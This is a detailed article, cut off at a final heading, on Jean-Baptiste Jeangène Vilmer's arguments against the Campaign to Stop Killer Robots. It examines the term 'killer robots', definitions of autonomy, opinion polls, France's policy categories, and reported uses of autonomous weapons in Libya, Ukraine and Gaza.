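# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer's disagreement with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

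## Vilmer, the Campaign and the United Nations talks

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (born 1978) is a French philosopher, jurist and political scientist who between 2014 and 2022 argued in print against a ban on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets on their own. His opponents are the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that want the ban, most of them members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. He accused them of misleading the public with the term "killer robots", frightening it with machines nobody would ever build, and seeking a ban that had no sound basis. He also met the campaigners as a member of the French delegation when states first discussed these weapons at the United Nations.

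### Autonomous weapons and armed drones

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Participants in the United Nations talks usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS (SALA in French). An armed drone is different because a human operator, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, decides to fire and does so. In *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), Jeangène Vilmer used the Reaper, an American armed drone, as an example of how the two may look exactly alike. A piloted Reaper and an autonomous one would differ in their software, not their airframe.

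Specialists often classify weapons by the human's role in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, as with armed drones, a person decides to fire. With a human on the loop, as with some missile defences, the machine chooses and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises. Jeangène Vilmer (2014) used this scheme in *Terminator Ethics* but thought it too simple, since autonomy comes in many degrees and one system may switch between modes. By 2022 he found the scheme unconvincing.

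He put more weight on the difference between automated and autonomous systems. Phalanx, a defensive gun system that the US Navy has used since 1980, is automated in his sense because it responds to the same signal in the same way every time. He compared it to a drinks machine. An autonomous system decides whether and when to act in changing surroundings, which makes it less predictable.

He therefore defines LAWS as systems which, once activated, choose and strike targets without human intervention or supervision, and which adapt to a changing environment. In *Terminator Ethics* (2015), the English version of the same article, he added that the US government, a United Nations special rapporteur and the NGO Human Rights Watch all use a shorter definition, which covers any robotic weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from a person.

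He treated the two wordings as a long and a short form of one definition, but they are not quite equivalent. A missile defence system that fires by itself while an officer watches, ready to switch it off, arguably meets the short wording because it needs no further intervention. It does not meet the long one, both because someone supervises it and because it only repeats a fixed routine. Two people who say they accept the same definition can therefore disagree about whether it covers weapons that navies have had for decades.

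### The law of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Two of its duties come up constantly in this dispute, and Jeangène Vilmer (2015) explained them for newspaper readers in *Encadrons l'usage des robots tueurs* ("Let us regulate the use of killer robots"). Distinction means telling civilians from combatants, and proportionality means weighing the damage an attack causes against the military advantage the attacker expects from it. Both require judgement on the spot, which critics of autonomous weapons doubt a machine can exercise.

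Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check that a new weapon is lawful before they put it into service. Jeangène Vilmer reported that every state at the 2016 talks accepted that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and that all but China and India accepted the duty to carry out such checks and their value. The states could not agree on whether autonomous weapons would ever pass these checks.

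The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2013 France proposed discussing autonomous weapons there, and it chaired the first informal meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Eighty-seven states attended, and 24 national delegations and several NGOs spoke. Talks have continued under the CCW since then.

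The choice of forum was contentious. Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2016 that opponents of the weapons wanted to move the subject from the CCW to bodies more favourable to a ban, including the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on unlawful killings whose definition Jeangène Vilmer quoted, had raised the subject there in a report in April 2013. Jeangène Vilmer also wrote that some governments cared more about keeping the subject at the CCW, where consensus gave them some control, than about moving the discussion forward, and that the NGOs were no longer fooled.

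### The Campaign and its first demand

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report on the growing autonomy of military robots and the dangers of sending fully autonomous ones into battle. The Campaign launched on 23 April 2013. That day, Hamer (2013) reproduced its demand for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" in *Stopping the deployment of "killer robots"*. The Campaign wanted states to outlaw the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both by treaty and in their national laws.

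The Campaign's call for a "pre-emptive" ban meant that states should prohibit the weapon before anyone used it. Including "development" and "production" put engineers and manufacturers under the ban as well as commanders. The words "fully autonomous" have caused the most trouble, because the two sides understand them differently. Ban advocates mean a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, while Jeangène Vilmer and the French government mean one that escapes human command altogether.

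Jeangène Vilmer named Human Rights Watch, Article 36, PAX and a dozen or so other NGOs as founders of the Campaign. Article 36 is a British organisation named after the rule on checking new weapons, and PAX is a Dutch peace organisation. He traced NGO pressure on the subject further back, to 2009 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts.

The coalition has grown a great deal since. At the United Nations in New York in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) spoke for more than 270 organisations in over 70 countries. By then it was asking for a treaty that would both regulate and prohibit. The treaty would require meaningful human control over all weapons systems, and ban systems that people cannot properly control and systems that target people. Under the Campaign's standard, meaningful human control requires a person to know enough about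 the target, the context and the likely effects to decide on an attack. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not meet that standard.

Jeangène Vilmer had noticed the NGOs moving towards this standard as early as 2014, but the shift was gradual. The subtitle of Human Rights Watch's *Plaidoyer contre les robots tueurs* (2016) still mentioned the need for a pre-emptive ban. His objections from 2014 and 2015 are mainly to the 2013 demand, and not all of them apply to the current one.

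### A scholar with government posts

Vilmer was interested in the subject before he worked on it for the French state. From 2011 to 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher in law at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied armed drones, targeted killing and military robots. His first essay on what he then called lethal autonomous robots dates from December 2012.

In 2013 Vilmer joined the policy planning staff of the French foreign ministry. According to his *Short CV* (2024), his portfolio there included autonomous weapons until 2016. He was part of the French delegation at the Geneva meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016. In June 2016, two months after the last of these meetings, he became director of IRSEM, the armed forces ministry's research institute, where he stayed until 2022. From 2020 to 2023 he also sat on the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, and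 he helped draft the opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons that the committee published in April 2021.

In 2014, 2016 and 2021 he noted in his articles that the views were his own and committed no institution. Readers may still consider his government posts when weighing his views, but the early texts gave them little information about those posts. The byline of the 2014 article describes him as a teacher at Sciences Po, the Paris university, and a member of an institute of humanitarian law. *Le Monde* introduced him in August 2015 as a philosopher and jurist. At both dates he was working on autonomous weapons for the foreign ministry and had already represented France in Geneva. By 2016 the French government was calling a pre-emptive ban premature. He was open about all this from 2016 on.

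Vilmer's role in the talks does not weaken his arguments about law or ethics, which anyone can check. It matters more for his statements about what the NGOs intended, because those rest on his own testimony as a party to the talks. He also did not simply repeat France's official position. In 2014 he described a very narrow definition of LAWS as a way for states to make the problem disappear, and two years later France proposed a narrow definition.

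### The texts, and whom they criticise

The main text is Jeangène Vilmer's December 2014 article on whether "killer robots" should be banned, published in *Politique étrangère*, a French journal of international affairs. It already contains nearly all his later arguments: the objection to the name, the doubts about "full" autonomy, the reply to the moral case for a ban, and the preference for rules. The American journal *Ethics & International Affairs* published a shortened English version online on 23 March 2015, three weeks before the second Geneva meeting. English-speaking readers will mostly know this version, which is not always as exact as the original. For example, Jeangène Vilmer wrote in French that Heyns had asked in 2013 for a moratorium, which is a pause, but in the English version this became a call for a ban.

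The *Le Monde* article of 17 August 2015 is short and sharper in tone. In it, Jeangène Vilmer responded to an open letter of 28 July, whose signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky, calling for a pre-emptive ban. He remarked that killer robots had not yet claimed any victims but had at least managed to set off a media panic. Most of the article discusses how armies might use such weapons acceptably.

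His account of the Geneva debates appeared in *Politique étrangère* in 2016, with an English version that September. He wrote it as a participant in the third meeting, and it deals more with the negotiations than with the merits of the weapons. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer 2021), published on 2 June by the American online magazine *War on the Rocks*, explained and defended the opinion of the Defence Ethics Committee, which rejected fully autonomous weapons for the French forces but held that partially autonomous ones could be acceptable under conditions. Its tone towards campaigners is milder, and he granted that scholars and NGOs had already made most, if not all, of the committee's recommendations. In the last text, a 2022 book chapter developed from a talk given in October 2021, he again discussed the Campaign by name and gave the fullest account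 of his philosophical position, which is that weapons should be judged by their consequences.

Vilmer mostly wrote of "NGOs" or "opponents" rather than the Campaign itself, and these terms covered organisations, philosophers such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and sometimes states such as Pakistan and Cuba. The 2015 letter in *Le Monde* was a separate appeal. PAX is the only member of the Campaign that he accused of a specific fault, which was dropping a word when it cited an opinion poll. He cited Human Rights Watch's definition as common ground with the US government, without criticising it. His claim that NGOs exploit ambiguous words to draw existing weapons into the debate was therefore an accusation against a whole movement, and his evidence of a fault by one member does not automatically count against the others.

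His last known statement on autonomous weapons is the 2022 chapter, and he has apparently moved on to other subjects. Between 2022 and July 2026 he was French ambassador to Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, and the books he has published since are about intelligence, Chinese influence operations and the return of war. His profile on a Canadian research network's site, *Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer*, lists him as ambassador-designate to Tanzania from 10 August 2026. By early December he was working there, and *France pledges to bolster ties with Tanzania in promoting tourism* (Said, 2026) reported his visit to the tourist police in Arusha.

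## Is the name "killer robots" misleading?

In the English *Terminator Ethics*, Jeangène Vilmer argued that the name "killer robots" confuses the public and that the NGOs benefit from the confusion. He wrote that they use the same "more neutral terms" as states, such as LAWS, when speaking to diplomats, and save "killer robots" for the general public. He thought the term's appeal lay partly in being sensational, but more in being broad. A killer robot need not be autonomous, so the term can also cover mines, missiles and, "above all, armed drones". People then confuse the "evil" robots of science-fiction films with aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. He called this mistake the "Terminator Syndrome", after the film about a murderous android, and wrote that it "propagates misinformation and should be resisted".

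Jeangène Vilmer was harsher in the French original of *Terminator Ethics*. He called the confusion "entretenue", which implies that somebody keeps it going, and the result "désinformation", a word that usually suggests intent. He also described the drones as "victims" of the syndrome, so he was defending their reputation as well as asking for clearer language.

Vilmer conceded that the NGOs were not alone in using the expression. He credited the philosopher Robert Sparrow with introducing it in a 2007 article and noted that the political scientist Armin Krishnan used it for a book in 2009. The Campaign therefore adopted an existing term, although Sparrow was hardly an outsider, since he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Vilmer also used the term himself. The titles of his 2014 and 2015 articles contain both "Terminator" and "killer robots", and the headline of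 his piece for *Le Monde* contains "robots tueurs". He did not think the official vocabulary was much clearer. He wrote that replacing "robot" with "LAWS" got rid of the humanoid from the films but left everyone with the equally obscure word "autonomy".

### Did the campaigners bring in armed drones?

At least two of the best-known NGOs did not switch vocabulary for diplomats. On 15 May 2014, at a side event during the first Geneva meeting, the speaker from PAX (2014) said, "I will just use the word killer robots". Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), published ahead of the same meeting, uses both the technical term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the popular one in its first sentence. Other organisations may have behaved as Vilmer described, but he gave no examples.

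Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) and PAX's *Deadly Decisions* (2014), the report that Vilmer criticised, did not ask for a ban on drones either. *Losing Humanity* uses "killer robots" as another name for fully autonomous weapons. In *Deadly Decisions*, Ekelhof and Struyk wrote that even advanced drones have a human in the loop, and they considered Phalanx and Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against rockets, "not yet fully autonomous". PAX wrote on the report's web page that killer robots "do not exist yet", although armed drones clearly did.

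Still, the campaigners did not keep drones and autonomous weapons entirely separate. Human Rights Watch describes armed drones as "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons, for example in *Killer Robots*, its introductory page for the general public. The ban does not cover precursors, but the word encourages readers to see today's drones as an early stage of the weapons they should fear. In December 2013, an American drone strike in Yemen hit a wedding convoy and killed at least 13 people. Ekelhof and Struyk's chapter on accountability uses the strike as an example of "transferring the blame to machines", although the drone was remotely piloted.

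The habit continued in October 2024, when Human Rights Watch and two other organisations urged France to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their examples of a "dangerous slippery slope" included armed drones that drop laser-guided bombs in Burkina Faso and Ethiopia.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts who studies advocacy groups and is fairly close to the campaigners, agreed with Vilmer on this point, though she was not answering him. She told a reader of her blog that "people including campaigners are unhelpfully conflating the two". She added that the Campaign did not want a taboo on armed drones that keep a human in the loop, and that a separate movement opposed those drones.

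So Vilmer had grounds for saying that campaigners sometimes blurred the line. But he offered no evidence for his stronger claim, that they liked the name mainly because it blurred the line. He also cited no evidence that members of the public mistook drones for the robots in films.

### The survey and the missing word

His second charge, made in the French text, is that people want to frighten the general public ("effrayer le grand public") with "totally" autonomous weapons, even though producing them is in nobody's interest. His example was PAX's use of an opinion poll.

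Carpenter (2013) reports the poll in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*. Less than three weeks after the Campaign's launch, she had the polling company YouGov put two questions to 1,000 Americans. Before the first question, respondents read that a human controller pilots drones remotely, but that several countries were developing robotic weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend towards such "completely autonomous" weapons in war. The second question was whether they would support a campaign for a global treaty requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life.

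| Answer | Completely autonomous weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

In Carpenter's survey, 55% opposed the weapons and 26% favoured them, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Vilmer reported that a majority of Americans were "firmly opposed", in quotation marks, but the survey had no answer with that wording, and 39% of respondents chose the nearest one, "strongly oppose". The error matters a little because he then called the opposition to total autonomy "unanimous", when about one respondent in four approved. He was right that military people were the most hostile, as Carpenter found the highest opposition among troops on active duty.

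PAX had its own reason to cite the poll. The Martens clause, a provision of the law of war dating from 1899, appeals to the "public conscience" where no specific treaty applies. Ekelhof and Struyk argued that states should treat a weapon as unlawful if citizens disapprove of it strongly enough. A 55% majority in one country is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

*Deadly Decisions* says that "the majority of the U.S. respondents oppose autonomous killer robots". As Vilmer said, the adverb is missing, although the survey used "completely", not "totally". But he also misquoted PAX, leaving out "killer" in his English version so that the opposition was to "autonomous robots". The omission matters because Ekelhof and Struyk had explained two pages earlier that killer robots were another name for fully autonomous weapons, and they distinguished them from drones on the same page as the poll.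 Someone who saw only the sentence about the poll might have thought that Americans had rejected every kind of autonomy, but a careful reader of the report would not have.

"Completely" also meant less in the survey than Vilmer supposed. He took "totally autonomous" to describe a machine beyond anyone's control, which nobody would build. Carpenter's respondents were judging weapons that choose targets and fire without a human in the loop, which is close to Vilmer's own definition of LAWS. Even with "completely" restored, the poll is still evidence of opposition to the weapons that states were discussing in Geneva.

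### Why the campaigners kept the name

None of the campaigners or their sympathisers seems to have answered Vilmer by name, though they did answer others who had made the same charge. In 2013, Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva to Gregory McNeal, who had accused Human Rights Watch in *Forbes* of "scare tactics". She accepted that campaigners simplify complicated matters in press releases, as all good campaigns do. From her conversations with them, she concluded that the label "was always more about engaging the media", and that it had worked. One of her readers had the opposite worry from Vilmer's, that comic-book language would make a serious subject easy to laugh off.

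Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign at the time, wrote that it needed striking images and had placed a remote-controlled "robot" outside the British parliament for its launch in 2013 (Wareham 2018). She said it had still been careful not to show the weapons in human form, "to avoid confusing science fiction with actual trends". She also described her reluctance to share a stage in Munich with Sophia, a talking humanoid machine that told the audience it was not a killer robot. This is close to Vilmer's concern about the films. Wareham had been less strict a few years earlier. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study based on interviews with leading campaigners, lists two of her 2014 pieces in its bibliography, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

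The more substantial answer is that the campaigners' objection was never about a revolt of the machines. At the Geneva side event, the PAX speaker called the issue "first and foremost" an ethical one, about surrendering decisions over life and death. *Popular Science*'s *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, written in response to the same 2015 open letter that Vilmer attacked in *Le Monde*, makes a similar point. The journalist, who had once dismissed the whole subject, wrote that apart from a fringe, the critics want to preserve "the human decision to kill" and do not fear a "Terminator-style robot uprising". This answers the charge that campaigners believe in the films, but it does not quite answer Vilmer's complaint about what the public hears in the name "killer robots".

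### Does the name frighten people?

Carpenter had tested whether the wording affected people's answers in her 2013 survey. In the first question, half of the 1,000 respondents read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the second, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots by name. The answers hardly differed. She concluded that the NGOs were "channeling popular concern" and had not manufactured it.

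The words "killer robots" appeared only in the survey's question about the campaign, so she did not directly measure whether they make people more hostile to the weapons. She could also have missed a small effect of the name, because with 500 people in each half, the survey's stated margin implies that chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points. And a single phrase in a questionnaire is unlikely to affect people the way years of headlines do.

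Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young went further in a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018, which they summarised on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science-fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether people read the words "killer robots". Neither change significantly affected the views of the sample as a whole.

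However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when they were asked about films first. Something like the Terminator Syndrome may therefore exist among devoted fans, but they are a small part of the population. Only a few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

These results count against the idea that the name scares the public into opposition. They are weaker evidence on whether people confuse autonomous weapons with drones, which is the problem Vilmer described. Carpenter's 2013 question explained the difference between the two, so her respondents had little chance to confuse them. To test his claim properly, a researcher would have to use the term "killer robots" without explaining it and then ask people what they had pictured.

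It is also unclear how firm the opposition is. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question and gave some respondents more context. In a post on Duck of Minerva (2016), he reported that support rises when people hear that the weapons are more necessary. He added that this is different from measuring attitudes "in a vacuum", and that he and Carpenter agreed on much, though not on survey methods. Carpenter, on Duck of Minerva (2016), was more sceptical of a study "purporting to prove" that the public was less hostile than she had found.

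Horowitz's finding supports Vilmer to some extent, since it suggests that a question asked without context records a first reaction rather than a settled conviction. But telling people that a weapon is necessary is bound to increase support for it, and a story about a massacre by mistake might reduce it. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a research notice published in February 2026, adds that many of the American experiments described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval.

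Later polls cover many more countries. The Campaign paid for a survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out in 26 countries in December 2018. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported it.

The newest figures come from researchers with no stake in the ban. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including France, China and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). A defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, although its description contained neither "killer robots" nor "autonomous weapons". People evidently dislike the idea even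 when the name isn't used.

But the dislike was mild. The average for this system fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues found that people's answers were much more closely tied to whether they thought AI good for society than to whether they objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions, with weights of 0.74 and −0.17 on a common scale. The researchers point out that they had described a defensive system, and they expect moral objections to weigh more heavily against one built for attack. Averages on a seven-point scale are not comparable with the 61% of 2018, so the two surveys do not show that opposition has softened. They do suggest that the size of the majority against these weapons depends a good deal on what people imagine.

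In late 2026 the coalition still calls itself Stop Killer Robots, even in front of diplomats at the United Nations, although Vilmer said that NGOs reserved neutral terms for diplomats. The technical term used alongside the name has changed more. In 2012 and 2014 Human Rights Watch equated killer robots with "fully autonomous weapons". The October 2024 appeal to France refers to "autonomous weapon systems, also known as killer robots", and its definition covers any system that, once activated, selects a target and uses lethal force based on sensor data alone. Vilmer had accused PAX of quietly dropping the word "fully", and ten years later the definition itself no longer included it.

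## Do "fully autonomous" weapons exist, and what would a ban cover?

Vilmer cared about the missing word "fully" because his main argument against the Campaign depends on it. In *Terminator Ethics* he called fully autonomous weapons a "false problem". He argued that people design, program and deploy every weapon, so "fully autonomous" would be accurate only for a machine that other machines had designed and programmed. He also argued that nobody will build a weapon outside human control, because armies have no use for a weapon whose actions nobody could predict. Yet almost everyone dislikes the idea of such a weapon, and he accused the ban's supporters of directing this dislike at every other kind of autonomy, including that of weapons armies already own.

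France relied on the same reasoning at the 2016 talks. According to Jeangène Vilmer, its delegation said that commanders need to follow events and keep operational control, and that a machine is useful only if it is predictable. Britain also thought that fully autonomous weapons might never exist. Jeangène Vilmer blamed the loose use of the phrase not only on campaigners but also on manufacturers and governments, which he said used it to show off their products. His example was the Brimstone missile, although people still decide what Brimstone looks for and where.

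### Two meanings of one phrase

Ban advocates call a weapon fully autonomous when it attacks without meaningful human control, even if people designed and programmed it and an officer sent it to a particular valley for two hours. Under France's much narrower 2016 definition, the weapon must have no communication or control link to the chain of command and must be able to teach itself, so that its behaviour is not entirely predictable.

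Vilmer shows that nobody will build the French kind of weapon, which would choose its own wars. To answer the campaigners, he needed to show the same about weapons that choose their own targets, and he did not. An army might want such a weapon very much, as long as it behaved predictably enough within that valley.

Jeangène Vilmer also used "fully autonomous" in the looser sense. When he classified weapons by whether humans were in, on or out of the loop, he called the last group "fully autonomous weapons" and gave electronic jamming systems as an existing example. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that it was incorrect to speak of a fully autonomous weapon. He was reporting a common classification, though, and never much liked it. Using it, he noted that states accepted supervised weapons only for defence and against objects, and unsupervised ones only if they did not kill. That left him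 with much the same question the campaigners were asking, which was whether unsupervised autonomy could ever be acceptable when it was lethal and aimed at people.

Some existing weapons fit one of the two meanings but not the other. Phalanx, a naval gun, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches. The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator can guide it by camera, or it can home in on radar signals by itself. The autonomy of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors, is disputed. People still command all three weapons, since someone decides where and when to launch or switch on each one. But Phalanx in automatic mode and a Harop homing in on radar both select the object they hit.

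Jeangène Vilmer would separate these two, since he counted Phalanx as merely automated. In 2021 he added that mines and some air defences do not need to learn because their environment does not change. This is doubtful, since an airliner can stray into the range of an air defence battery, where its passengers are in danger precisely because the battery reacts as it always does. He did accept that there is no sharp boundary between automation and autonomy, and that one machine might steer autonomously but fire automatically.

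Swarms, groups of machines that coordinate among themselves, are the hardest case. A commander can set where and when a swarm operates, so it need not be outside command, but nobody can examine each target when hundreds of machines divide the targets among themselves. In 2016 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told the Geneva meeting that meaningful human control of a swarm was impossible. Vilmer thought swarms were perhaps the most terrifying risk of all, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the only weapons worth fearing are ones nobody will build.

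### Is "meaningful human control" too vague?

Under the Campaign's standard of "meaningful human control", an operator must know enough to decide on an attack. Vilmer objected that nobody knows exactly what "meaningful" means. He expected so many interpretations that states would never agree on a ban based on the standard.

Jeangène Vilmer also criticized the alternatives. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and he remarked that nobody knows what an appropriate level is either. Britain promised that its weapons would always be under human control, but held that programming could count as control. A machine that searches for targets on its own might then be "under human control" because somebody once wrote its software. Campaigners wanted to add an adjective such as "meaningful" to rule out that interpretation.

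The Campaign's standard is vague. An officer who sends a Harop against any radar within a large area knows the type of target, but not which radar it will find or who will be standing next to it, and the standard does not settle whether that is enough. But Vilmer himself compared the standard with concepts from just war theory, such as last resort and proportionality, which he called equally vague and debatable. Armies still have to apply proportionality, so the comparison is a better argument for defining the standard more clearly than for abandoning it.

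France's second objection in 2016 was that meaningful human control contradicted full autonomy, since a weapon that people can meaningfully control is by definition not autonomous. That is true under the French definition, but it is hardly an objection to the Campaign, which wanted to outlaw weapons that lacked such control, not add it to fully autonomous ones.

### How to ban a weapon nobody plans to build

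Vilmer wrote in 2014 that governments could exploit a narrow definition of LAWS. A state can define them as completely uncontrollable machines, then dismiss the problem by observing that such machines have little military value and will surely never exist. His example was Japan, which told the first Geneva meeting that it saw no need to develop weapons "completely out of control of human intervention". He also quoted a February 2014 warning from Nicholas Marsh of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who expected some states to back a ban but to "set the threshold for autonomy so high" that the ban would spare every robot they wanted to deploy.

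Vilmer nevertheless wanted a restrictive definition, to keep drones, missiles and missile defences out of the discussion. France has had one ever since, and the most elaborate version is in the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), which he helped to draft. The committee defined two categories:

- **LAWS** are lethal systems "capable of changing its own rules of operation particularly as regards target engagement", beyond the framework that people have set, and able to act without any assessment of the situation by human commanders.
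- **PALWS**, partially autonomous lethal weapon systems, are systems to which commanders, having assessed the situation, may assign identification, classification, interception and engagement. They do so under their own responsibility, within limits of time and space, and with technical safeguards.

The committee rejected only the first category outright. "Engagement" means firing, so a PALWS may find, choose and attack a target by itself once a commander has set the limits. Vilmer classed the Harop, the Kargu-2 and a Chinese model used in swarms as PALWS. The French position therefore permits most of what campaigners want to restrict.

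He acknowledged the objection that France, by rejecting something nobody ever wanted, was making the realistic weapons legitimate, and called it "a legitimate concern". He replied that the committee had not meant to legitimise anything. He argued that people tend to treat "autonomous" as all or nothing, although armies will add autonomy by degrees, and that the new category moved the discussion to the weapons that matter. Whether a PALWS was acceptable would depend on conditions such as trained operators, legal reviews and a way to abort the mission.

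The conditions are a substantive answer to the objection, and the committee took them seriously. The good intentions are a weaker answer, because the objection was about the effect of the definitions. Besides sorting weapons into types, the committee took a position on what a treaty may cover. Its sixth principle is that any future refusal of LAWS, "whether under French or international law", should not extend to PALWS that remain under human command.

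The opinion also weakens the 2014 argument. The committee considered LAWS possible in the medium term and saw no reason to think that terrorist groups or certain states would forgo them. It wanted France to prepare for their "likely" use by an enemy. It even accepted that, in exceptional cases, a machine that overrode its instructions might bring an operational advantage that commanders would find acceptable. Vilmer had therefore put his name to a text that accepted that an uncontrollable weapon might be built and might sometimes be useful.

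Other French definitions were broader. In July 2020 two members of parliament, Gouttefarde and Ganay, defined LAWS as weapons that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. By 2022 Vilmer was presenting a nearly identical definition as the most widely accepted working definition. A Harop hunting radars arguably fits this definition, although he still wrote that LAWS did not exist.

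The campaigners' main attack on the French position predates these definitions. Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) has a chapter on France's "trouble jeu", or murky game. President Macron had declared himself "categorically opposed" to killer robots, yet his diplomats offered only a political declaration without legal force. The Campaign suspected that the armed forces ministry and the arms industry were tempted by the technology, and listed French projects such as Neuron, an uncrewed combat aircraft. It also called the demand for a precise definition before negotiations a delaying tactic, since states settle definitions while they negotiate. The Campaign was criticising France rather than Vilmer. He had conceded in 2016 that disarmament treaties usually leave definitions to the end, but he thought this case was different because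 the weapon did not exist yet.

### From "fully autonomous" to sensors

In 2018 the Campaign still called its target "fully autonomous" weapons, and agreed with France that nobody had developed any. The later definition rests on sensor data, and *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020), a paper for the NGO Article 36, explains the reasoning most clearly. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a computer analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met, all over a period of time and an area in which no person is involved. Mines and Phalanx both work this way. The definition applies regardless of how intelligent the machine is or whether it learns.

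Human Rights Watch now defines autonomous weapons in this way and says that some "have existed for years". Vilmer could claim this as proof of his earlier charge that opponents wanted to extend the debate to existing weapons.

But he had accused them of doing it by exploiting ambiguous words, and the new definition is clearer than the old one. It excludes the armed drones he most wanted to protect, because a human operator decides to fire them. The campaigners also don't want to ban everything the definition covers. Human Rights Watch (2021) wanted to prohibit only weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control and those that target people. The rest would remain legal, with obligations to keep them under such control. A navy could presumably keep Phalanx for shooting down missiles. Vilmer was right about how far the debate would reach, but campaigners state their definition too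 plainly for his charge of deception to fit.

Existing weapons were also worth examining. Vilmer reported in 2016 that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, was interested in automated defences because it expected autonomous weapons to evolve from them. He agreed that this change would be hard to see because it would happen in the software.

### Libya, Ukraine and Gaza

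In May 2025 Stop Killer Robots told states that autonomous weapons were no longer a future problem, and referred to reports from Gaza and Ukraine. It spoke of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy", a weaker claim than that machines had chosen whom to kill.

The most famous case is Libya. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops the year before with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", which were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But the panel did not identify a particular attack that a Kargu-2 had carried out in this mode, or anyone it had killed that way. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the weapon could not attack unless an operator pressed the button. Within three months of the panel's report, Vilmer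 classed the same weapon as only partially autonomous. The two labels do not contradict each other, because he and the panel were using different definitions.

A common form of autonomy in Ukraine is more limited. A pilot selects the target vehicle on a screen, and the drone's software steers the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out some attacks with no human involvement. This is the strongest claim from the three wars, but it relies on the manufacturer's own account.

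The best-known evidence from Gaza concerns software that proposes targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using a system that identifies terrorists. Even if the report is accurate, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes and carried them out. The case is closer to that of the operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, and a ban covering only autonomous weapons would not affect it.

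In a statement to the UN expert group (GCSP (2024)), the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said the world was "dangerously close to the full realisation of LAWS", or lethal autonomous weapons systems. It cited a study by RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that the parts and expertise for a basic system were widely available. The Centre was giving an assessment and did not report an attack.

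So weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves do exist, and Vilmer's premise holds only for machines under no human command at all. It is unclear whether one has already killed a person whom no human selected. None of these three cases proves it, but the lack of proof is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an attack by a piloted drone and one by an autonomous drone can look identical from the ground.

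### The definition at the United Nations

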